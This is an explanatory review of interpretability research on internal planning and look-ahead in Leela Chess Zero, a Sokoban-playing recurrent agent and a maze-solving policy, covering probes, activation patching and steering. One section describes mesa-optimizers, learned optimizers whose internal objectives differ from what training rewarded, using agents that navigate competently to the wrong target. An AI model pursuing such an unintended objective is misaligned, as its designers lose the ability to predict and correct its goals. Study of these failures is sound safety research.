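# Evidence of internal planning and look-ahead in game-playing neural networks

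## The games, the networks and the methods for looking inside them

A game-playing neural network is a program that has learned, from recorded games or from trial and error, to choose moves in a game such as chess, Go or Sokoban. Most strong game programs add a search, which is a separate routine that tries out possible moves, the replies to them and so on, then picks the move with the best prospects. Some networks play well without search, and in the past few years researchers have begun to look inside them to find out how. Such a network might work out future moves in its internal computation. Or it might have learned many rules of thumb that link features of the present position to good moves, without representing what comes after. The network's moves alone may not show which of these it is doing.

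### A strong player without its search

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, has the usual two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes a position s and returns a pair, (p, v) = f(s), where p gives a probability for each move and v estimates how the game will end. The search, a Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one line at a time, starting each line from the position on the board. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet visited often. When a line reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to the averages of all the moves that led there. After many such lines, the program chooses its move by the visit counts. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver,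 Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives AlphaZero's speed as 80,000 chess positions a second. Its match against Stockfish, a conventional engine, allowed a minute per move, enough time to search nearly five million positions.

Training relies on the same search. It turns the visit counts into a probability distribution π and adjusts the network so as to make this quantity small:

(z − v)² − π · log p

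Here z is the actual result of the game (−1, 0 or +1). The first term grows when the network misjudges the result, and the second grows when it gives little probability to moves that the search visited often. The full formula also adds a penalty on large weights. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. The network thus learns to give, in a single evaluation, an answer that the search needed hundreds or thousands of evaluations to find.

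*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, measured how strongly AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go, played with and without search. It used the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. With search, the program rated 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move, rated 3,055. That was 2,130 points lower, but only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, a program that used search and had beaten the European champion in 2015.

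Chess shows the same pattern, though its ratings must be compared with care. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 list that rates Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, at 3444, both with search. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested a Leela network without search against weakened versions of itself and one other Leela network, and it rated 2268. On the chess site Lichess, their bots rated between 2099 and 2306, depending on the speed of the games. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) cites a Lichess bot that used a slightly smaller Leela network and reached more than 2600. The difference may come as much from settings and opponents as from the networks, since the bots of Sandmann and colleagues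 picked their first five moves partly at random.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) report in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that one searchless network from DeepMind is rated 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess but 2299 in an engine tournament. They credit the best such networks with "human master strength" and think that "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence. The only recorded games against people outside Lichess are from a short exhibition, described in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), in which BT4, a newer Leela network, beat a player rated above 2100 by five games to none. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested a 191-million-parameter Leela network, which reached a rating of 2374 in an engine tournament using one evaluation per move.

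A forward pass, meaning one run of the network from input to output, starts from a single position and has a fixed number of layers, so none of this strength can come from searching a tree of five million positions. Some form of look-ahead might still fit into those layers, but so might many shortcuts. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn that the geometric pattern is usually good and play it without representing the capture that follows. Good moves alone therefore can't show whether a network is looking ahead or using a shortcut (the next section discusses what counts as planning or search). To find out, researchers studied three networks that are small enough for their internal computations to be analyzed in detail.

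### Leela's chess network

The chess studies mostly examine a Leela network called T82. It is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a separate list of numbers for each token, while T82 keeps one for each of the board's 64 squares. At every layer, each square's list contains 768 activations, the numbers that the network computes for a given input. Researchers can therefore ask what the network stores "on" h4 or g6 after layer 10, a question that has no clean counterpart in most architectures.

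Attention heads pass information between squares. Each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that set how much information each square receives from every other. The network has 360 heads, 24 per layer. In a few dozen of them, the weights closely match the way a knight, a bishop or a rook moves.

At the end, the network gives a score to each pair of squares: the square a piece leaves (the source) and the square where it lands (the target). The score depends only on the final activations at those two squares. The network then removes illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. Most of the studies use only this part of the system, called the policy network, and not the second output, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. Because the score for the present move depends on its own two squares, Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might represent future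 moves at their own squares somewhere in its middle layers.

T82 was trained on games that an earlier Leela network had played with tree search, and its target was the search's distribution of visits over moves. This makes it reasonable to suspect internal look-ahead, but not certain, because the training rewards a correct output however the network computes it. The original network took the last eight positions as input, so researchers who wanted to alter a board slightly and observe the effect would have had to invent a matching history. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained it a little further, until it played equally well from the current position alone.

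In this literature, a "move" is one turn by one player, which chess players call a half-move or ply. The player to move makes the 1st move, the opponent makes the 2nd, and the first player makes the 3rd. A position's principal variation is the best sequence of moves for both sides from that position.

### The Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle in which a figure moves around a walled grid, one square up, down, left or right at a time. If it moves towards a box on the next square, it pushes the box one square in the same direction, provided the square beyond is free. It cannot pull boxes. The level ends when every box is on a target. The versions the studies use have four boxes and four targets.

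The figure can only push a box from behind, so some mistakes cannot be undone. A box pushed into a corner stays there. A box against the outer wall can slide along it but never leave it, so the level is lost unless there is a target along that wall. The game does not signal the error, and the player may place the other three boxes correctly before running out of options. In its general form the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the puzzle. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a classical search program on the small levels of their study, and it took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level.

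The agent that learned to play this game is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design. "Conv" stands for convolutional, which means that the network computes the activations for each location from a small patch around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. An "LSTM" is a kind of network with a memory that carries over from one time step to the next. The version in most of the studies has three layers and runs through them three times before each action, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run is called a tick. Because the memory also carries over between actions, the DRC can continue unfinished work during the next action, whereas T82 starts afresh at each position.

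The DRC's activations form channels, grids with one value for each location on the board. Each layer has 32 channels of output and 32 of memory, so across the three layers there are 192 numbers for every square. The whole network has 1.29 million parameters, about a hundredth of T82. (The counts that Guez and colleagues printed are different; Taufeeque and colleagues asked them, and some turned out to be typographical errors.)

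The design does not include the rules of Sokoban, and no search runs during training or play. The agent learned from reward alone: +1 for a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their agent for about 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels, and it then solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own for 250 million steps. Their agent received a symbolic 8 × 8 board, while Taufeeque and colleagues' agent received a 10 × 10 image that included the outer walls. Any agreement between the two groups' results therefore comes from separate networks of the same design.

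### The maze policy

The third network navigates mazes, and researchers study its goals more than how far ahead it looks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) uses a network from an earlier project by Langosco and colleagues. It is a convolutional network with 15 layers and 3.5 million parameters. Its input is a 64 × 64 pixel picture of the maze, and it chooses to move in one of four directions or stand still. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares.

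The network trained for 200 million steps in 100,000 different mazes, with a reward of +10 for reaching a piece of cheese. In all of these mazes, the cheese was within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. Going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner therefore earned nearly the same reward, so training did little to favor one goal over the other. In the tests the cheese could be anywhere, so the two goals could lead to different places. Most of the work on this network concerns 32,768 activations about halfway through it, arranged in 128 channels that are each a 16 × 16 grid.

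### Reading activations with probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to answer a question about the game from a network's activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The simplest kind, the linear probe, has a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k. It computes the weighted sum w_k · g of the activations g for each answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. In Sokoban, for instance, Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the activations at one square whether the agent will later push a box off that square, and in which direction.

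A probe trained on thousands of positions may learn to work out the answer itself from the board layout, which the activations also carry. Its score therefore means little without a control. Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. This copy still passes on information about where the pieces stand but has learned nothing about chess, so any accuracy there comes from the probe itself. The probe scored 15% on the random copy and 92% on the trained network. For their control, Bush and colleagues gave their probes the raw board. They also kept the probes small, with 160 weights connecting 32 activations to five possible answers, which is too few to learn much Sokoban.

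Each control has a weakness. Random weights scramble the position as well as leaving it uninterpreted, which makes the probe's task harder than it would be with the plain board. A probe given only one square of the raw board has no information about the neighbouring squares, whereas the network's activations at that square already incorporate information from them. Beating either baseline shows that the network has done some useful processing, but how much of that processing is look-ahead depends on what the probe is trained to predict.

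Boxes never pass over most Sokoban squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. The Sokoban studies therefore report F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's predictions of a given class that are correct) and recall (the share of that class's true cases that the probe identifies).

Even when a probe passes every control, the information it detects may be a by-product of some other computation, with no effect on what the network does. Taufeeque and colleagues say that a researcher must also change the activations so that the probe's output changes, then check that the network's behaviour changes to match.

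### Changing activations

Activation patching starts with two inputs that differ in one detail, such as a chess position in which a knight sacrifice wins and a copy in which an extra pawn spoils it. The researcher runs the network on both, then reruns it on the first, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the second. If the probability of the sacrifice drops sharply, the choice depended on information held at that square in that layer. Repeating this for every square and layer can show where such information is held and how it moves through the network.

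The map depends on the pair of inputs, because patching reveals only what differs between them. If the extra pawn attacks the square where the knight lands, even a crude rule of thumb will give a different result. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for alterations that change the strong network's output but barely affect a much weaker network's.

Resampling makes the same replacement but uses a different donor, one that shares a chosen feature with the original and may differ in everything else. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in the maze network's channels that seemed to track the cheese with activations from another maze. If these channels carry the cheese's position and little else, two predictions must both hold. A donor maze with the cheese in the same place should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, and a donor maze with the cheese elsewhere should send the agent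 to that new place.

Zero-ablation turns off a component by setting its output to zero. In a chess network, researchers can zero one of the 4,096 attention weights in a head, so that one square no longer receives information from one other square through that head, and check whether the network becomes less likely to choose the best move. A large effect shows that the network was relying on the connection. The method is less precise than patching because zero may never occur there in normal play, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers an unusual input. A later section discusses the harder question of whether ablation can also show that planning happens in one particular place.

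Steering adds a vector to the activations, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector usually comes from a comparison. Mini and colleagues ran the maze network with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference in activations, the "cheese vector", during later runs to test whether the agent would stop pursuing the cheese. They also tried a simpler intervention, writing one large value into a single channel at a location they chose. Like probing, steering needs a control, because adding a large enough vector in any direction will disturb a network. Sandmann and colleagues, who steered Leela, repeated their experiment with 50 random vectors for comparison.

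Unlike a probe, all four methods show that activations influence the output, but none of them alone is enough to determine what the activations mean. A square may matter because the network represents a future move there, or because a piece on that square guards something now. An intervention is stronger evidence when it produces a specific new behaviour that the researcher predicted than when it only makes the play worse, since there are many ways to make a network play worse.

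### Log-odds

The chess studies measure the effect of an intervention by how much it lowers the log-odds of the correct move. If the network assigns that move probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)).

Jenner and colleagues report one effect as an average reduction of 1.88 in the log-odds of the correct move. If the network initially gave that move a probability of 50%, the odds were 1 to 1 and the log-odds were ln 1 = 0. The intervention lowers the log-odds to −1.88, so the odds become e^(−1.88), or about 0.153 to 1. Probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the move's probability falls from 50% to 0.153/1.153, or about 13%.

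The same reduction always divides the odds by about 6.6, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. A move at 90% falls to 58% and is still the network's first choice, so a large reduction in log-odds need not change the move that the network plays. A move at 99% falls only to about 94%. The reason for using log-odds is that a difference in percentage points would make an intervention look weak whenever the network was confident.

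## What would count as planning

Researchers can agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether it plans, because "planning" has a behavioural meaning and several internal ones. Guez and colleagues, who designed the Sokoban agent, used the behavioural meaning, under which an agent plans if it handles unfamiliar situations well, learns from relatively little data and makes good use of extra thinking time. They considered a network that had learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and were reluctant to say that its inner workings disqualified it.

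Later studies, such as that of Bush and colleagues, define planning by what happens inside the network instead.

### Plans, search and look-ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They then set two tests for whether a network "causally represents" one. Let z_t be the network's activations now, s_k a possible state of the game at a later step k, and a_k the action the agent takes there. Some simple model m, such as a linear probe, must predict the later actions with reasonable accuracy:

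a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), for k > t

This must also hold after a researcher edits the activations. If an edit makes m predict that the agent will push a box left instead of up, the agent must push it left.

The formula concerns what the agent will do in a given state, not at a given time. This suits the Sokoban agent, which does not seem to keep an ordered list of actions. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action n steps ahead, and these did poorly. Probes that predicted the direction in which a box would leave each square did much better, and following those directions from square to square gives the box's route.

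This definition doesn't require the plan to be good or the agent to have considered the plan's results. An agent that picked a route by rule of thumb and stored it would meet it. Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly, as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. The plans may be incomplete and the evaluation may be rough, but the agent must compare more than one plan.

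Bush and colleagues use a definition that falls between these. They say an agent plans if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions. Reinforcement learning researchers usually also require an explicit world model, a separate component that predicts how the environment will change after each action, but Bush and colleagues accept any method of prediction.

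Evaluation is the hardest of their three conditions to test. Researchers can use a probe to show that a plan exists and an edit to show that it affects behaviour. To test for evaluation, Bush and colleagues looked for cases in which the agent drops or improves a bad plan, while Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan and did not find one. This difference partly explains why the two groups reached different conclusions about agents of the same design. Bush and colleagues described something close to search, while Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their agent does not search.

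The chess studies mostly concern look-ahead, which means using representations of future moves to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues distinguish looking ahead along a single line of play from comparing several lines, which they say might be called search. A player who sees that giving up a rook forces checkmate has looked ahead, even without considering any other move.

A network can represent a future move without looking ahead. Leela, for instance, might choose its first move by a rule of thumb and compute the likely third move only to estimate who will win. Editing its representation of the third move would then leave the first unchanged.

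Some language models represent information about a later word in activations that they don't use to choose that word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets, and trained probes to predict the final rhyme from activations at the line break, before the second line begins. The probes worked in the largest model of each of three families. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In one model, Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In the largest Qwen and Llama models almost none did, so those models had the information at the line break but didn't use it from there.

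In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set a stricter test. Suppressing the representation of a later word must remove that word from the output and change both the next word and at least one word in between. Otherwise the model may be choosing the later word only when it gets there, which they call improvisation. They also have a "can't say" category, which includes edits that turn the output into nonsense. Such an edit meets these conditions but may only have disrupted the model.

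### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the search through possible designs was done by a person.

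Training searches through possible settings of a neural network's weights, so Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer. If the trained network also runs a search, they call the network a mesa-optimizer. The two can have different objectives. The base objective is what training rewards, and the mesa-objective is what the network's internal search uses to score its options.

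"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door. The definition matters for AI safety because a mesa-optimizer could stay competent in a new setting while pursuing something its designers did not intend.

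Mesa-optimization adds an explicit objective to search. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimizer, a claim discussed in a later section. The definition is imprecise, though. Hubinger and colleagues write in a footnote that they assume search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Evan Hubinger later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define".

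### Goals without plans, and heuristics without either

A network may steer towards something without working out how to get there. A goal representation is a set of activations that encode what the network steers towards, such that changing them redirects its behaviour. A plan represents the route. Researchers can distinguish the two by editing them, since changing a goal representation should send the agent to a different place, while changing a plan may send it to the same place by another route. A goal representation is also a weaker notion than a mesa-objective, because the network need not use it to score alternatives.

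The other alternative to planning is a large set of heuristics, meaning rules that map features of the current position to an action without representing what follows. Thousands of these rules, each raising the scores of some moves and lowering the scores of others, might together choose the same moves as a planner. This is plausible because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and Jenner and colleagues cite evidence that networks of this kind tend to sum the results of many shallow computations.

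The boundary between heuristics and look-ahead is not sharp. A rule that favours knight forks refers only to the present position, yet it works because of the capture that would follow. It seems reasonable to call a network's computation look-ahead only if some activations represent the future move itself and the rest of the network uses them.

Planning and heuristics can also coexist. AlphaZero's search relies on a network's quick estimates at every step, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. The question is whether a network contains only heuristics.

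### Four hard cases

A program that looked up its moves in a table of the best move for every possible chess position would play perfectly, but it would not be planning under any internal definition. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model that learns each answer separately will never be a mesa-optimizer. Whoever filled in the table did the planning, just as the designer of the bottle cap did the optimizing. Taufeeque and colleagues require the model m to be simple because a complicated m could contain a copy of such a table.

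A network trained to predict the evaluations of a search-based chess engine is harder to classify. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction. This is the DeepMind network mentioned earlier, with ratings of 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs.

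The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it is not a lookup table. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that it has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. Their tests measure the network's answers, so they don't show whether it also carries out steps similar to Stockfish's. They write that their program "cannot explicitly plan ahead".

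If a network works through a line of play layer by layer, more layers should help. In one experiment, Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a smaller network while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Accuracy on puzzles was 55% with two layers, 41% with four, 80% with eight, 81% with sixteen and 80% with thirty-two. Depth evidently helps up to a point, but it would also help a network that combines simple features into complicated ones.

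When the program is winning easily, several moves may receive the top score, and it can switch between different ways of winning without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move in such cases. A player with a lasting plan would not switch like this, but the network could still be looking ahead, because it could work out a new line every turn and have no reason to stick with the previous one.

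The paper's original title called this "grandmaster-level" chess, and critics objected. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, an online post, noted that the rating of 2895 came from about 150 games against people who had chosen to challenge a bot. Its author also guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points above those of the international chess federation, which requires 2500 for the grandmaster title. One of the paper's authors replied with unpublished results in which the program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in fast games and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people, and the critic withdrew the objection. The revised paper has a new title and limits the claim to human opponents.

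The reason for the gap between the two ratings matters more to the question of planning than the label does. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that bots would play on, that ratings for people and bots may not be comparable, and that bots punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. We would expect tactical mistakes from a player that judges positions well but calculates poorly, though they would also fit a player that calculates only a few moves ahead.

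The third case is a network with a fixed number of layers. It can't run a long loop that examines one line after another, but the number of layers does little to determine how many lines it can process in parallel. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a network whose designers built a tree search into its computation. If a network learned to represent several continuations at once, score them and choose the best, it would meet Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search.

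To count as searching, a network must score what it predicts will follow from each option. Scoring the available moves is not enough, because every policy network does that, even one made only of heuristics. It can still be unclear what counts as a score. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes how, in the Sokoban agent, the representations of two possible routes for a box suppress each other until only the one with the stronger activations remains. The section on how that agent builds its plan discusses whether the strength of an activation is an evaluation of the route.

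The last case is an agent that drifts towards a visible reward, for example by always stepping to the neighbouring square nearest to some cheese. Its behaviour looks purposeful, and it follows the cheese if someone moves it. If its activations encode where the cheese is and editing them redirects the agent, it has a goal representation. But even then it has no plan, because it never represents a step beyond the next one. Without a plan, it gets stuck when a wall leaves only a route that starts by leading away from the cheese.

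### From strong play to planning

Before anyone had looked inside these networks, there was an argument that a strong one would have to plan. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that if a plain network could learn to play chess well, it would plausibly have to perform "something like a tree search" internally. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The network plays well in positions that it has never seen.
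2. There are far too many positions for it to have memorized the answers.
3. So it has learned a general method of choosing moves.
4. Only search, or something like it, is general enough to play this well with the computation available.
5. So the network searches internally.

The first three steps hold up well, and the small overlap between puzzles and training data in the study by Ruoss and colleagues supports them. The fourth is where the argument fails. Hubinger and colleagues defend it with a small model. Suppose the environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a total amount P of optimization to spend. It can spend f(x) of this on building a network that performs an amount x of optimization by itself in each situation, and must spread the rest over all N. Training then favours the x that maximizes

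(P − f(x))/N + x

An internal search is worth building if the environment is varied enough. Suppose P is 1,000, and building the search uses 100 of it but adds 5 in each kind of situation. With 10 kinds of situation, each gets 100 without the search and 90 + 5 = 95 with it, so the search is not worth building. With 1,000 kinds, it is, because each gets 1 without the search and 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 with it.

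Chess positions vary, but they do not each need a completely different policy. A rule about knight forks or exposed kings is useful in millions of them, so the effort of learning a good heuristic does not have to be divided in the way Hubinger and colleagues' model assumes. They acknowledge that the model makes many questionable assumptions, and they also give reasons why training might not produce search. Training uses far more computation than a single run of the network, which favours working out good rules in advance, and so does any limit on running time. By this reasoning, search is less likely in Leela, which has 15 layers and no memory between moves, than in the Sokoban agent, which can carry unfinished computation forward.

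The conclusion is also stronger than the premises could support. Even if some positions can't be solved without calculation, a network might solve them by following a single forcing line, and it might do so only in those positions. Nor do blunders show that a network doesn't look ahead, since it may be looking ahead badly.

### What each hypothesis predicts

We cannot distinguish the hypotheses by playing strength, so we have to compare their other predictions. The table shows what we would expect to see if each hypothesis were the complete explanation.

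| Hypothesis | Probes | Edits to activations | Extra computing time | Unfamiliar levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead along one line | Find future moves that the same probe cannot work out from the board | Changing a future move changes the present one | The line grows longer or more accurate | The network copes with new layouts if the rules of the game stay the same |
| Search | Also find rejected plans and a value for each | Lowering the value of the best plan makes the network switch to the next best | The network compares more plans and chooses better in hard positions | It also finds another route when the obvious one fails |
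| Goal representation without a plan | Find the goal but not the route | Moving the goal changes the destination | No gain once the network has located the goal | The agent follows the goal to new places but gets stuck when it must first move away |
| Heuristics only | Find features of the present position, and future moves only as far as these features give them away | Changing a feature changes the move, while future moves have no special role | Little or no gain | Play gets worse where familiar features no longer indicate good moves |

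A probe may predict some future actions even in an agent that does not plan. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, suggest that such an agent's activations may be just a more compact description of the current state, and they expect a planning agent's activations to carry more information about what comes next. The difference between the two kinds of agent is therefore in how much a probe can predict.

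Giving a network extra computation time can test for planning only if the network can use that time, and Leela's can't. The Sokoban agent can, and it solves more levels when researchers make it wait. But this gain might not come from planning. The agent's layers pass information mostly between neighbouring squares, so a network with the same design that used only heuristics might also need several ticks of computation before a wall on one side of the board could affect a decision on the other. The gain is better evidence of planning if the plan represented in the network improves during the wait.

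An agent's results on unfamiliar levels can be misleading evidence about whether it plans. It can succeed without planning, because a heuristic that depends only on a box's immediate surroundings will work just as well on a larger board. An agent like the one with the red doors could also plan competently but go to the wrong object. It therefore helps to look at how the agent fails. If it takes an efficient route to the wrong place, it has kept some ability to navigate and is pursuing a different goal, whereas if it wanders or gets stuck, it may only have learned rules that suited its training levels.

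## Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues tested whether T82 looks ahead, in the sense defined above, and they illustrate their experiments with one puzzle. White moves a knight to g6, checking the black king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn on h7. This opens the h-file, so White can checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The first and second moves both land on g6, and the third lands on h4.

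If the network represents future moves at their own squares, as Jenner and colleagues guessed, the activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6, even though the rook has not yet moved there. A later study of the newer network BT4, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that the information that decides a move gathers on the move's source and target squares over successive layers. That result concerns the network's immediate move, so the guess about later moves had to be tested separately.

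### Puzzles that a weak network can't solve

To find positions in which T82 was especially likely to look ahead, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess generated automatically from human games. In each one, the player to move has an advantage that only one move preserves, and Lichess supplies the principal variation. All the puzzles in the study have a principal variation of at least three moves.

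Many puzzles of this kind are easy for anyone who recognizes the pattern. To remove them, the researchers used a much weaker Leela network called Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- Little Demon 2 gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation, so that every one of them was hard to find.
- T82 gave at least 50% to each of those moves, so that it solved the puzzle.
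- Little Demon 2 gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the reply was obvious and the 3rd move was predictable in principle.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, 2.5% of the original set, mainly because the weak network could solve so many of the others. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve later results, but they added the filter itself because of early results. In a post about the project, Jenner and colleagues report that their first experiments, on unfiltered puzzles, gave noisy results and often small effects, and that the filter immediately made the results cleaner.

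The filter removes puzzles that the tiny network Little Demon 2 can solve, but the remaining puzzles may not require look-ahead. T82 is about 280 times as large and may solve some of them using rules of thumb that Little Demon 2 has no room for.

### Choosing what to alter

Activation patching also requires an altered copy of each puzzle. The researchers first took replacement activations from other puzzles at random, but this made many parts of the network seem important without singling any out. Small changes to the puzzle that spoiled the best move in a non-obvious way worked much better, and the researchers used the weak network to find such changes automatically.

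A program makes a few hundred candidate positions for each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square. It keeps a candidate only if T82's probability for the original best move falls below 10% while Little Demon 2's log-odds for it fall by no more than 0.2. A drop of 0.2 would take a move from 5% to about 4%. The program also rejects changes that clearly improve the player's position, such as one that leaves the enemy queen open to capture, because the original move may then look worse only by comparison. From the remaining candidates, it picks the one that changes Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

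In the example, the altered square is h6. A piece there blocks the rook's check between h4 and h8, so the knight sacrifice no longer works. The problem appears only when the rook arrives.

### The importance of h4

The researchers then patched one square in one layer at a time. In the example, patching h6 has the largest effect in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. The early effect of h6 is expected because the two inputs differ only there, and the late effect of g6 is expected because the network computes the score for the knight move partly from that square. But nothing in the architecture requires h4 to matter.

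The same pattern appears across the dataset. Patching the target square of the 3rd move in layer 10 lowers the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to dividing the odds by about 6.6. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares that were neither the altered square nor the target of the 1st or 3rd move. Those largest effects average only 0.55, a factor of about 1.7. This comparison is demanding because the researchers fixed the 3rd-move square in advance but picked the square with the largest effect from the other 61 after seeing the results.

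They repeated the experiments using the network's log-odds of winning instead of its log-odds of the correct move, and got similar results. This is a useful check but not independent evidence, because both outputs depend on the same 15 layers.

The effect is much too large for h4 to be just another square. It is harder to say what the network stores there. Whether the rook can reach h4, and whether Black guards that square, are facts about the present position, and a detailed rule for this kind of sacrifice could use them without representing the rook's move as something that comes later. Jenner conceded part of this point in an interview with Daniel Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, saying that the interventions are "less obviously about look-ahead" than the probe is. The argument for look-ahead is that the researchers could not think of another reason why the target of the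 3rd move, in particular, should matter so much in thousands of different puzzles. (The next section discusses whether learned patterns could be that reason.)

Jenner and colleagues also don't know why the target square matters so much more than the source square (d4 in the example). The same asymmetry may exist in BT4. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* identifies a component, late in that network, that is active on the target square of the network's preferred move in 79% of cases. The corresponding component for source squares is active in only 2% of cases, although other components may cover the remaining ones.

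### An attention head that links the two moves

If the network uses information stored at h4 to choose a move to g6, that information must get from one square to the other. Only attention heads can move it directly, so Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn. The 12th head in the 12th layer, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

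In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square (from h4 to g6 in the example). Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time".

To test this, they set that one weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would take a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights in the head to zero together had a much smaller effect. It is remarkable that a single weight can matter so much, since the network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position. The head's location also fits the patching results, in which the 3rd move's target square is important around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st move's target square becomes more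 important after layer 12.

The head only partly explains the network's look-ahead. In most puzzles, removing the connection lowers the log odds of the right move by less than 1.5, and the network often still prefers that move. Jenner and colleagues think that other heads may also carry information back from future moves.

### Heads that follow the moves of the pieces

Some of Leela's attention heads have weights that follow the moves of one type of piece. These heads seem suited to working out what a piece could do after it moves, such as a rook placed on h4. Jenner and colleagues inspected the weights in random positions and found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly over the layers. There seem to be very few for queens, probably because the rook and bishop heads already cover the queen's moves. The researchers left kings out of this analysis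 because they rarely make the first move in these puzzles, and pawns because they capture differently from the way they move.

Such heads are unsurprising because the network's input already lists, for each square, the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. The researchers wanted to know whether the network uses these heads to work out the consequences of a future move.

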